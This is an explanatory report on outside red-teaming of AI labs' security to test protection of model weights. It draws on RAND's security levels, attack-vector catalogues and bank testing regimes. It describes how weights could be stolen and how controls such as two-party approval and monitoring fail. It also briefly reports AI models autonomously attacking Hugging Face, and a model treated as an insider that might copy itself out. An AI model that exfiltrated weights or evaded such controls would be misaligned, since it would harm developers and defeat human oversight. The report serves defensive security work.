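# Third-party red-teaming of AI labs' security as a test of model-weight protection

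## What red-teaming a lab's security means

A security red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a chosen adversary would, to test how well its defences hold. At a company that builds advanced AI, the natural target is the model weights, the files that contain what a trained model has learned. AI companies say they protect these files from theft. A third-party red team, which comes from outside the company but may be paid by it, can test that claim by trying to reach the weights through the company's networks, staff or buildings.

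### What a thief would take

A language model consists of a fixed structure, called its architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called its weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. The weights of the strongest models fill terabytes of storage. Nearly all the money a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Those figures are from 2024, but the gap between them matters because a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but an engineer could memorise it, and someone who holds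 the weights may be able to infer it from them.

Customers normally use a model through the developer's own service, where the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer has none of these controls over a stolen copy. Whoever holds it can run it on other hardware, remove the limits the developer trained into it, and pass on copies that nobody can recall. RAND counted one clear leak of this kind and a second, arguable one by 2024, both involving models among the strongest of their day. The press reports behind that count concerned a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

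Using a hosted model without permission is a lesser problem than holding its weights, because the host can cancel a login or switch the model off, and neither step would affect a copy of the weights on someone else's machines. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly got into Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced the model, which it billed as too dangerous to release. According to Fortune (2026), which was relaying a Bloomberg story, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location with help from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. On this account, the intruders had access to a hosted model but not a copy of its weights.

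### Why a company's own word is weak evidence

Anthropic responded to the Mythos story by saying that it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That may well be correct, but readers could not check it, and the lack of any indication is evidence only to the extent that the monitoring in place would have detected such activity.

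A company can also be honest about its security and still be wrong. RAND found that most intrusions by the more advanced hacking groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have all suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

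Secrecy, much of it legitimate, makes the difficulty worse. A company that published its defences in detail would help attackers, so outsiders tend to hear the conclusion without the evidence. RAND accepted this need for confidentiality but pointed out that, as a result, one security team's idiosyncratic judgement may have consequences far outside its company when a model could endanger the public.

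The public sometimes hears about a security incident from the victim before it hears from the developer whose models caused it. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one such case. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI acknowledged a few days afterwards that its own models were responsible. Nobody stole weights in that incident, and the order of the announcements does not show what OpenAI knew or when.

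### Four activities with similar names

A company can hire outsiders to check its security claims, but "tested" can refer to several kinds of work. People often confuse four of them: the compliance audit, the penetration test, the security red team and the red-teaming of a model's behaviour.

In a compliance audit, an assessor compares what an organisation does with a written set of controls, which are safeguards such as a password rule or a log of who opened which file. A familiar example is SOC 2, which TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* describes as a voluntary standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for service providers that look after sensitive data. An auditor might take a list of everyone who left the company last year and check that each of them lost access on time. If they did, that is good evidence that the company follows its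 rule about leavers. It is not the auditor's job to find out whether an intruder could get in some other way.

Penetration testers look for flaws that an attacker could exploit, usually in a defined system. The work goes beyond running an automated scanner, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the standard method, testers study the system with full knowledge of it, list its likely weaknesses, and then try to find out which ones an attacker could use. A company might give two specialists the design documents for its customer login page and a fortnight to try to get past it. Their findings would apply only to the login page, and would be limited by the time, resources and skill they had.

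A security red team starts with an adversary to imitate and a goal. NIST's glossary defines a red team as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an enterprise, and the stated purpose includes showing what works for the defenders as well as what fails. The team may combine technical attacks with deception by email, by phone or in conversation. Suppose a company authorises outsiders to try to reach its weight storage, tells very few of its staff, and lets the team choose the route. The team might ignore the login page and call the help desk pretending to be an employee. The exercise then also tests whether the defenders notice and how they respond.

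Even official documents don't clearly separate these last two jobs. NIST lists both red-team exercises and attempts to get past a building's physical entrances as extensions of penetration testing, so a company could use either name for quite different amounts of work. Audits and exercises overlap too. FedRAMP is the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, and its *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises* explains that a provider must carry out a red-team exercise or hire an accredited assessor to do it. An assessor must then validate the plan and the report, so an assessor may only have confirmed that the exercise took place, without attacking anything.

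Red-teaming a model's behaviour tests the model rather than the lab's security. The testers try to make the model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. A developer can report months of this work by outside experts without providing any information on whether someone could steal the weights.

AI red-teaming and cyber red-teaming have developed separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. No cyber paper described a team exploiting an AI component, and no AI paper reported the usual groundwork of a cyber exercise, such as agreeing terms beforehand or scanning for weak points. The paper argues that the fields should merge because attackers take the path of least resistance,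 whichever kind of flaw that involves. It also presents the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that forcing it into a cybersecurity framework would slow progress at a time of rapid change. The case for merging has some force for weight protection, because RAND's list of routes to theft includes a prompt that causes a model's host system to run an attacker's code. But a team trying to steal weights would use such a prompt to get into the system, and would have little interest in making the model give a rude or dangerous answer.

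### A common scale for attackers and defences

A report that a lab withstood an attack means little unless it also describes the attacker. By 2024, several developers had published policies that promised stronger safeguards for more capable models, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. RAND observed that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, and that without some shared calibration, different organisations could reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. *Securing AI Model Weights* was meant to give developers and policymakers a common technical language for discussing security.

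*Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Five of its six authors worked at RAND. According to Irregular's page on the report, the sixth, Dan Lahav, is the chief executive of Irregular, an AI security firm, so one of the scale's creators has a commercial interest in how much security AI companies decide they need.

Operational capacity (OC) ranks attacks by the people, skill, time, money and prior access behind them. A security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the operational capacity with the same number, so an SL3 system should stop an OC3 attack. The table condenses both sets of definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces from the original.

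| Attacker class | People, time and budget | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise; several days; up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the organisation | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most professional attacks of moderate effort or without a specific target |
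| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or, for an insider, few resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions; a year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
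| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years; up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The figures indicate capability rather than actual headcounts. RAND treats the classes as thresholds on a continuum, with each class able to do everything the classes below it can. OC3 is unusual because it groups a gang of outside professionals with a lone disgruntled researcher who already has a badge and a password. RAND puts them together because defending well against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

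The leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. An OC5 operation has ten times the workforce and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. These budgets understate what a state can do because, as RAND notes, states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so another operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer.

The table's definitions also give weaker assurance at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is only one that could plausibly be claimed to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

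Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They write WSL1 to WSL5 for weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights. A company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights, so a company that claims "SL4" needs to specify which of the two it means.

### The case for attacking

Each level describes which attackers would fail. For each one, RAND also drew up a security benchmark, a list of the measures that it estimated, after consulting its experts, to be the minimum for reaching that level. RAND offered these benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". An auditor can confirm that a company has put every measure on the SL3 list in place, but ten experienced professionals with several months and a million dollars might still get the weights. The most direct way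 to find out is to have people of that calibre try.

RAND listed "advanced third-party red-teaming that reasonably simulates relevant threat actors" among eight urgent priorities for AI companies. It judged most of the eight feasible within about a year and said that companies had not yet implemented them comprehensively. About two years later, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, wrote that RAND's framework was still not fully implemented. They proposed that the US government organise exercises in which teams from its intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure, though they were mainly concerned with secret tampering with models rather than theft.

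If an outside red team reaches the weights, it has shown that a path to them existed and that a real attacker with the same skill and starting position could have taken it. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret. RAND identified 38 kinds of attack that could bring a thief closer to the weights, from exposed passwords to bribery, and warned that strength against one category does not make up for a gap in another. A team that tried half a dozen of them without success has provided very little evidence about the rest. How much its failure shows also depends on how good the team was, what access it had, and what the company had forbidden it to try.

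## Where weights are kept and how they could be stolen

A model works only while computers hold its weights in memory, so a developer can't just keep the weights locked away in storage. RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal deployment, public API deployment and on-premises deployment. Different people and software handle the weights in each, so a red team trying to steal a model has several places to look.

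### Five environments

During training, software spreads a model over many chips and repeatedly adjusts its weights. It also saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let engineers restart a run after a fault. A late checkpoint may be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. The engineers who manage the run can usually access these files, as can the storage system, the chip drivers and the machine-learning frameworks (shared code libraries that developers use to build models).

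RAND uses "research environment" to mean work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), rather than experiments on small ones. People need the most freedom in this environment. A researcher studying how a model reaches its answers may want to read or change any of its weights, often with third-party tools.

In internal deployment, a company runs a model for its own use. Most staff only send it requests and read the replies, but they do so from inside the company's network. The model may also do research itself. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for companies whose models write and run their own experiments, and they treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider that might copy itself out.

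Customers' software sends requests to a model through a public API (application programming interface). Customers never receive the weights, but the servers running the model use them to compute every answer. Some services also let customers fine-tune a model or see the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. The servers have to be online at all hours, so disconnecting them, the simplest protection, is not an option.

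In on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs its own copy of the model. The security of the weights then depends on that organisation's administrators, guards and suppliers, and the developer may see little of what they do. A successful defence of the developer's own buildings would not be evidence that this copy is secure.

### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

RAND groups its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. It included a vector if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that were not public. The table gives one case from RAND's collection for each category. Most of the victims were not AI companies.

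| Category and number of vectors | What the attacker does | A documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Makes a machine carry out the attacker's commands, usually through a software flaw | The LastPass breach began on an employee's home computer, in media software that had missed a security fix released over two years earlier |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Uses a password, key or login that belongs to someone else | In 2022 an intruder entered Uber by deceiving staff, and got past its login app the same way |
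| Undermining the access control system (4) | Breaks or deceives the mechanism that decides who may enter | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, which vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finds a wrong setting, a spare copy or a neglected login route | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with overly broad permissions |
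| AI-specific attacks (5) | Exploits machine-learning software, or reconstructs a model from its answers | Researchers extracted one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdrops, picks up signals that equipment leaks, or reaches a disconnected network | The security firm ESET identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach disconnected networks over 15 years |
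| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Reaches the machines, or a device elsewhere that connects to them | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Goes through a supplier of equipment, code or services | Intruders reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence (5) | Recruits, threatens or plants a person | A Cuban spy worked in US intelligence for well over a decade |

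Two of the AI-specific methods need no break-in. In model extraction, an attacker infers the weights from a large number of the model's answers. RAND's experts had views on this ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". In distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation doesn't require access to the original weight files, so a red-team exercise that aims only to reach those files doesn't test whether a lab can prevent it.

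The experts largely agreed about the first four categories in the table, which cover conventional digital security. They differed much more over physical access, suppliers, human agents and leaked signals, especially when the attacker was a state. RAND also judged eight of the 38 methods probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5, so a red team imitating a criminal gang would have no reason to try them.

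### Why strength in one category does not cover a gap in another

The categories often give a thief separate ways to steal the same files. As an invented example, suppose a thief has a 50% chance of success by bribing an employee and an independent 10% chance by hacking, which gives a 55% chance if the thief tries both. If the company then spends heavily on software security and cuts the chance of a successful hack to 1%, the thief's overall chance falls only to 50.5%, and a thief who knows about the improvement would skip the hacking.

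Attackers also combine categories. The LastPass intruders exploited the flaw in the media software to install a keystroke recorder, then used the employee's password to open sensitive company material. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, the attackers reportedly set up several front companies and attacked five vendors to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant. Testing each defence separately could miss a chain like this, because no single step reaches the target.

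A defence can, however, work against several categories of attack at once if every route has to pass through it. For example, a cap on how much data can leave a building over its network hinders both a hacker and a bribed engineer, though it would not stop someone from carrying out a disk. Much of the design work at the higher security levels consists of removing routes that bypass such defences, until only a few guarded routes remain.

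### What the main protections do, and how they fail

A company has to know where its weights are before it can protect them. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires the company to keep them on servers, not laptops, and either to block unauthorised copies or to search its network for them regularly. SL3 restricts the weights to a few centrally managed locations. No more than 20 people can make full copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy. If these controls have failed, an intruder might find a complete model on a forgotten, unmonitored server.

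Encryption makes a stolen file useless without its key, so an attacker is unlikely to attack the cipher and much more likely to look for a key that someone has left in a program. According to one count that RAND cites, 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contained unprotected secrets. The SL2 benchmark calls for a key management system, a dedicated service that keeps keys out of ordinary files. RAND's experts also described "break glass" access, which lets certain people in operations or legal departments reach sensitive material in an emergency, sometimes including every encryption key. An attacker who stole such a person's login could defeat several layers of protection at once. Many experts think the weights are too large to leak through a computer's electrical or acoustic emissions, but keys are small, and researchers have recovered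 them that way.

Even an authorised user should rarely be able to read the weights directly. At SL3, RAND proposes three designs for restricted interfaces. The first provides only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns text. The second lets researchers run any code inside a secure environment but limits how much data can leave it. The third is an isolated room with no outside network connection, where people may not carry storage devices in or out. The weakness to look for in the first design is a function that only seems harmless. For example, if a tool returns a single weight on request, a user can ask for every weight in turn.

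RAND would limit the second kind of access to 100 people and direct access in the isolated room to 50. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Requiring approval from several people defends against one dishonest or compromised employee. Anthropic made an early case for this, calling it "two-party control". At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. The rule fails if the software has an override for urgent fixes, or if someone can edit the files directly without going through the approval system. It also fails if an intruder controls two employees' computers, because the intruder can propose a change from one and approve it from the other while both employees are asleep. For this reason, RAND's SL4 benchmark adds a delay,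 for example 24 hours, so that other staff can notice and block the change.

Encrypting weights in storage doesn't protect them during use, because a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing tries to protect them at this stage with a trusted execution environment, an area of hardware that shields data from the rest of the machine. In RAND's version, the key never leaves this area, which runs only audited code that can output nothing except the model's response. If this protection is missing or badly configured, an intruder who takes control of the host computer may be able to read the weights from memory, even if they are encrypted on disk.

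Monitoring is supposed to catch attacks that other measures miss. Under the SL2 benchmark, the company records every sensitive interaction in a log that people can add to but not edit. SL3 adds automated searches for unusual behaviour and regular checks by people. An attacker benefits if the theft resembles a normal research job, or if an alert sits unread over a weekend. Detection also has to be quick, because a company can't recover weights after they have left its systems. A company might plant a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when someone opens it. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

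Physical guarding matters because someone who can touch a machine can often plant a device that works later. RAND cites a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. At SL3, at least two locked or staffed entrances separate the servers from any public space. Guards search for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. A red team would look for a door that staff hold open, a contractor whom nobody questions, or a device that stays plugged in until the next search.

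### Stray copies, research tools and suppliers

Red teams have good reason to start with stray copies of the weights, which companies create for backups, debugging and experiments and may then forget about. Attackers exploited Uber's practice of keeping backups of user data in a less secure environment that it didn't use for live services. Thiergart (2025), who was lead author of the SL5 Standard a year later, said in her talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to move away from this. A company that kept a copy on a laptop would fail RAND's SL2 benchmark however well it defended its data centre.

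Research tools are a harder problem because researchers often want the same access that puts the weights at risk. RAND points out that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its users full access to the weights, so it satisfies none of the three restricted designs. Anyone who takes over such a user's session gets the same access. The company can rebuild the tools or move the work into an isolated room, both of which take up researchers' time, or it can accept the risk.

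The tools also bring in a lot of outside code. In December 2022, an attacker replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, with a malicious package that took data from the systems that installed it. RAND thought popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict SL4 review because they depend on so much other software.

A supplier can have access to a company's systems without having that company's defences. One recent example is Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses but does not develop frontier models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used the provider to get into those machines. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*,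 reports that the criminals wanted login tokens so that they could resell access to models, but that the data accessed over the course of the incident also included incomplete model weights belonging to a few customers. Some of the harm came through the cloud provider, a supplier to the customers' own supplier, and a customer that had tested only its own network, or even Fireworks' network as well, would not have tested that route.

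### What has changed since 2024

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, for a new model and described its security changes in fair detail. It listed more than 100 security controls. Two people now had to authorise access to weights, and employees' computers would run only approved software. Anthropic had also introduced preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the places where it keeps weights. These measures match several of RAND's recommendations, but they mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. In a longer report on the same safeguards, Anthropic accepted that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

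Comparable detail about the rest of the industry is scarce. In her talk, also from May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that none of this was public. Her work with security staff from across the industry informed her estimate, but it is informal and now well over a year old.

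Data-centre hardware has improved but still has gaps. In 2024 RAND described confidential computing on AI chips as not yet ready for production, with no protection against physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues report that by March 2026 commercial chips offered confidential computing to varying degrees. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relied on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and manufacturers still did not promise protection against physical attacks. The chips also had no defence against someone who combines several permitted operations into a forbidden one. New security features take years to design into a chip, so developers that want them have to influence manufacturers early.

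The SL5 Standard, a preliminary draft, proposes a much larger change to the buildings and networks. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system, although encrypted lines can join several sites. This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the most sensitive models. An enclave contains only the systems that have to use the weights directly, for training, fine-tuning, interpretability or running the model. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

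Nobody can write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Staff test and cryptographically sign each program before it runs, and the machines block anything unsigned. Faster and less controlled work takes place in the outer network, where AI models can run their experiments on confined machines. Hardware limits the flow of data out of each enclave, and larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. The equipment is in shielded racks behind double interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the room.

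Under this design, if the company followed the rules, an attacker could no longer expect to find a neglected copy on an ordinary server. The remaining targets would be the process for signing code, the disks in transit, the chips' suppliers and the few people with access. A red team would have to concentrate on these, and several require skills other than hacking.

Developers may want to train one model across several distant sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could prove infeasible under this design if large transfers have to go by disk. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents. The limit on outgoing data works only while the model is much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave, and would need replacing if that changed.

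Weight enclaves also cover only three of RAND's five environments. The isolated network is for training, research and internal use. It has no systems that the public can reach, so it cannot be used to run a public API or supply a model to a customer's own data centre. Thiergart had raised this problem in 2025, asking whether companies could continue to run models for users at SL5 at all. For models that serve customers, RAND recommended developing a sealed device that would run and fine-tune a model but could not output its weights.

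## Setting the scope and rules of an exercise

No exercise can try every route to a lab's weights, so the company and the red team have to choose a scope in advance, and a bad choice can make a company with weak security look secure. The scope consists of the attacker to imitate, the goal, the time allowed, and the systems, people and buildings the team may attack. The two sides also agree on rules of engagement, which cover what the team may do, what it must never do and who can stop the exercise.

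Financial regulators have the best-developed public procedure for red-team exercises in the sense used here, though they call them threat-led penetration tests.

### How regulators test banks

Three sets of official rules overlap. British regulators have used the CBEST scheme since 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains when they call for a test and who takes part. The European Central Bank (ECB) maintains TIBER-EU, a framework that national authorities can choose to adopt, and set out the current version in *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes testing compulsory for the institutions that authorities select, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU's method. In November 2025 the ECB adopted TIBER-EU for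 the compulsory tests of the banks it classes as significant, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

All three schemes divide the work in much the same way. A small control team inside the bank runs the exercise and manages its risks. An outside threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and how, and the testers carry out the attack. The blue team (the staff and suppliers who defend the bank) should learn about the exercise only after the attack has ended. A public authority follows every phase and reviews the main documents, including the scope.

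The table compares their timetables. The CBEST durations are indicative figures from the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*. DORA's testing interval comes from Article 26 of the act, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022).

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months | Scope document due within 6 months of the authority's notice |
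| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | 2 to 3 weeks of planning, then at least 12 weeks of attack | At least 12 weeks of attack |
| Closure | About 4 weeks; regulators then follow the repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer | Up to 10 weeks for reports and a joint replay of the attack; up to 8 more for a summary and repair plan | The same limits as TIBER-EU |
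| How often | When a regulator asks, when the firm asks and the regulator agrees, or after an incident | Every 3 years as a norm | At least every 3 years, unless the authority changes the interval |

The Bank of England says the average CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months. A European test would take more than a year if it used all the time allowed for preparation and closure. In both cases, the attack takes up less than half of the time.

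Neither the ECB nor the Bank of England treats the outcome as a pass or a fail. The authority signs an attestation at the end of a European test, which confirms only that the bank ran the exercise according to the rules. An AI company that wants evidence for a claim such as "SL3" needs more than these schemes offer, so it has to decide before the exercise starts which results would count against the claim.

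### Choosing the adversary and the goal

A bank chooses which attackers to simulate based on evidence about who is likely to attack it. The threat intelligence provider looks for exposed systems, leaked passwords and revealing posts by staff, and writes profiles of likely attackers. It then proposes scenarios with different attackers and methods, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Under the European Commission's rules, at most one of the chosen scenarios may depart from the evidence about current threats, for example by using an attack that nobody has seen yet.

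An AI developer that claims a security level has to base the test on that level instead. SL3 is a claim about OC3 attackers, so a test of it should include a professional crime group and a malicious insider, even if there is no sign that either is interested in the company. Threat intelligence can then help the team choose among the methods such attackers use. The limit of one speculative scenario also suits a lab less well than a bank, because few thefts of weights are public and some of the methods on RAND's list have no documented case.

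The Bank of England asks that every CBEST test consider insiders and suppliers. It has found simulations of highly privileged insiders valuable because they test controls inside the network, where defences may be weaker than at the edge.

Each scenario needs a goal that the team can show it has reached. In bank testing this goal is called a "flag", and the ECB requires at least one for every system in scope. A flag might be the ability to read confidential data, alter a record or interrupt a service. Few companies would want outsiders to handle their real model weights, so a lab worried about theft can plant a dummy file that looks like them and have the team steal that instead.

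A dummy weight file is a fair target only if the company protects it exactly as it protects the real weights. It should sit in the same storage, with the same encryption, logging and list of authorised users, and be about the same size. A team's success against a dummy on an ordinary server, or its failure against one guarded more closely than the real file, would show nothing about the security of the real weights. Unlike a honeypot, the dummy should set off only the alarms that the real weights would.

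Even a well-protected dummy weight file leaves two risks untested. The first is that an intruder could read weights from the memory of a working chip, because a dummy that sits in storage is never loaded onto one. The company could test this by running the dummy as a model with the usual architecture and random weights, though that would tie up expensive chips. The second is that people working with the real weights may have left stray copies behind, which a recently planted dummy can't reveal. The scope should therefore also count finding any readable copy of the real weights as a success. The team would record where the copy is and show that it has permission to read it, without opening or copying the file.

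The ECB wants at least one scenario each for loss of service, corruption of data and loss of confidentiality. Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, so a lab could devote all three scenarios to it. A lab that also fears tampering might have the team try to alter the dummy unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne go further and propose exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models by planting harmful behaviour in them.

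### Systems, people, buildings and time

For *Beyond Compliance*, Guenther (2020) interviewed security chiefs at large organisations about how they use testers. One complained that without a well-defined scope "you're paying a vendor to come and play in your networks." The advice was to concentrate testing on the "crown jewels", the data and systems that matter most.

That is good advice for setting the goal of a lab's exercise, but it could be a mistake to restrict the testers' routes in the same way. If a lab lists its weight storage as the only system in scope, the team can't reach it through the help desk, a developer's laptop or a forgotten backup. The ECB avoids this problem by defining the flags narrowly while letting testers enter and move through any part of the bank's IT infrastructure to reach them. It also encourages testing of the suppliers that support critical functions, and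 lets banks add backup and test systems to the scope.

Whether testers may break into buildings needs a separate decision. The ECB allows them to break in and plant a device if the bank has formally agreed and they stay within the law. The Bank of England says physical attacks may fall outside a CBEST test. Seven of RAND's 38 attack methods involve physical access, so a lab that borrowed the CBEST procedure without asking for physical testing could leave all seven untested.

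Commercial exercises can be short. In 2020, Guenther found that penetration tests generally lasted up to a week, and one vendor quoted for a three-week red-team exercise with two testers. RAND's OC3 attackers have several months. The European Commission's 12-week minimum is at the low end of that range, and three weeks is well below it. Testers also have less time to prepare than many real attackers. Banks make up for some of this by giving testers information or access, which the next section covers.

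### Who knows about it

The European Commission restricts knowledge of a test to the control team, the bank's top management body, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority, because security staff who expected a test would be more alert than usual. The participants use a code name where possible. In a CBEST test, the Bank of England usually allows only one expert in the control group for each system under test.

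The control team should also include senior people who are among the first to hear about serious incidents. If the defenders detect the testers and mistake them for criminals, they may call the police or an outside response firm, or shut down an important service. A control team member who hears about the incident can limit the response without revealing the test to everyone. Otherwise, the defenders should respond as they would to a real attack.

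Keeping the exercise secret could be difficult at an AI company if only a handful of engineers understand how it stores its weights, because at least one of them will probably have to help plant the dummy weights. If that person is also on call to investigate alerts, the company needs someone else to take those shifts, or it will be testing a defender who already knows about the exercise.

### The rules of engagement

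Testers need permission before they start, because without it they may be committing a crime. In Britain, the Bank of England warns testers to get permission for the systems in scope to avoid breaking the Computer Misuse Act. A CBEST project can't move past the stage of hiring contractors until the firm confirms that the legal contracts are in place.

A company can consent only to attacks on what it controls. If its weights are on rented machines, it also needs the agreement of the cloud provider, and perhaps of the company that runs the building. Guenther found that tests often covered an organisation's cloud systems but that the cloud provider generally took no part. Without the provider's agreement, testers can attack the customer's accounts and settings but not the provider's staff or management tools. The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI's research machines in October came through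 a cloud provider. The ECB recommends putting the right to test into supplier contracts, and the Bank of England allows a supplier's staff to join the control group. A lab has more power to negotiate such terms before it signs a large computing contract than a month before an exercise.

The contract also lists forbidden actions. The ECB's examples include:

- destroying equipment without permission, or changing data or systems in an uncontrolled way;
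- deliberately interrupting a critical function;
- attacking systems outside the scope;
- disclosing the results without permission;
- blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees.

The last of these rules out much of RAND's human intelligence category. Testers can partly work around this by simulating an employee who has already turned against the lab. The Bank of England suggests involving real staff in its insider scenarios, with genuine user profiles and working devices. Such a simulation can show how far a bribed researcher would get before anyone noticed, but not how many would take a bribe.

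Stop conditions set out when testers must break off the exercise. The control team can order a halt at any time if it fears damage to a system. Under the European Commission's rules, the control team's leader may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that put data, equipment or critical services at risk. The ECB also lists the discovery that a real attacker has already got in as a reason to stop. These conditions reflect banks' fear of disruption. A lab should also make the red team stop as soon as it can read real weights, because the lab can't recall a copy of them the way it can restart a crashed server.

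Some weaknesses are too dangerous to leave unfixed until the final report. If the threat intelligence provider in a CBEST test finds a serious weakness, it has to tell the control group immediately, and the firm may fix it. The testers can then simulate the weakness in the attack, so they don't lose a route they found fairly. If a lab fixed the weakness and ruled the route out, the test would overstate how secure the lab had been.

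The testers end up with passwords, keys and a description of how to break in, all of which would help a thief. The ECB therefore wants contracts to hold testers to security standards at least as strict as those of the bank being tested. After the test, the testers must securely delete the stolen credentials, tell the bank which accounts they compromised, shut down their remote-control channels and remove any backdoors. The Bank of England has firms remove personal information and technical details, such as server names, from reports before regulators receive them. An AI developer could do the same before it shows a report to a government or a customer.

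### Live systems or a replica

The testers can attack the systems the company uses every day or a copy built for the test. In *Cybersecurity Assessment Parameter Profile (CAPP)*, a guide from a US Navy research centre, Russell and Jackson (2018) describe settings ranging from live systems through simulations to scenarios on paper, and argue that each has its uses. Bank regulators firmly prefer live systems. The ECB designed TIBER-EU for them, and the Bank of England requires them unless there are legal or ethical obstacles.

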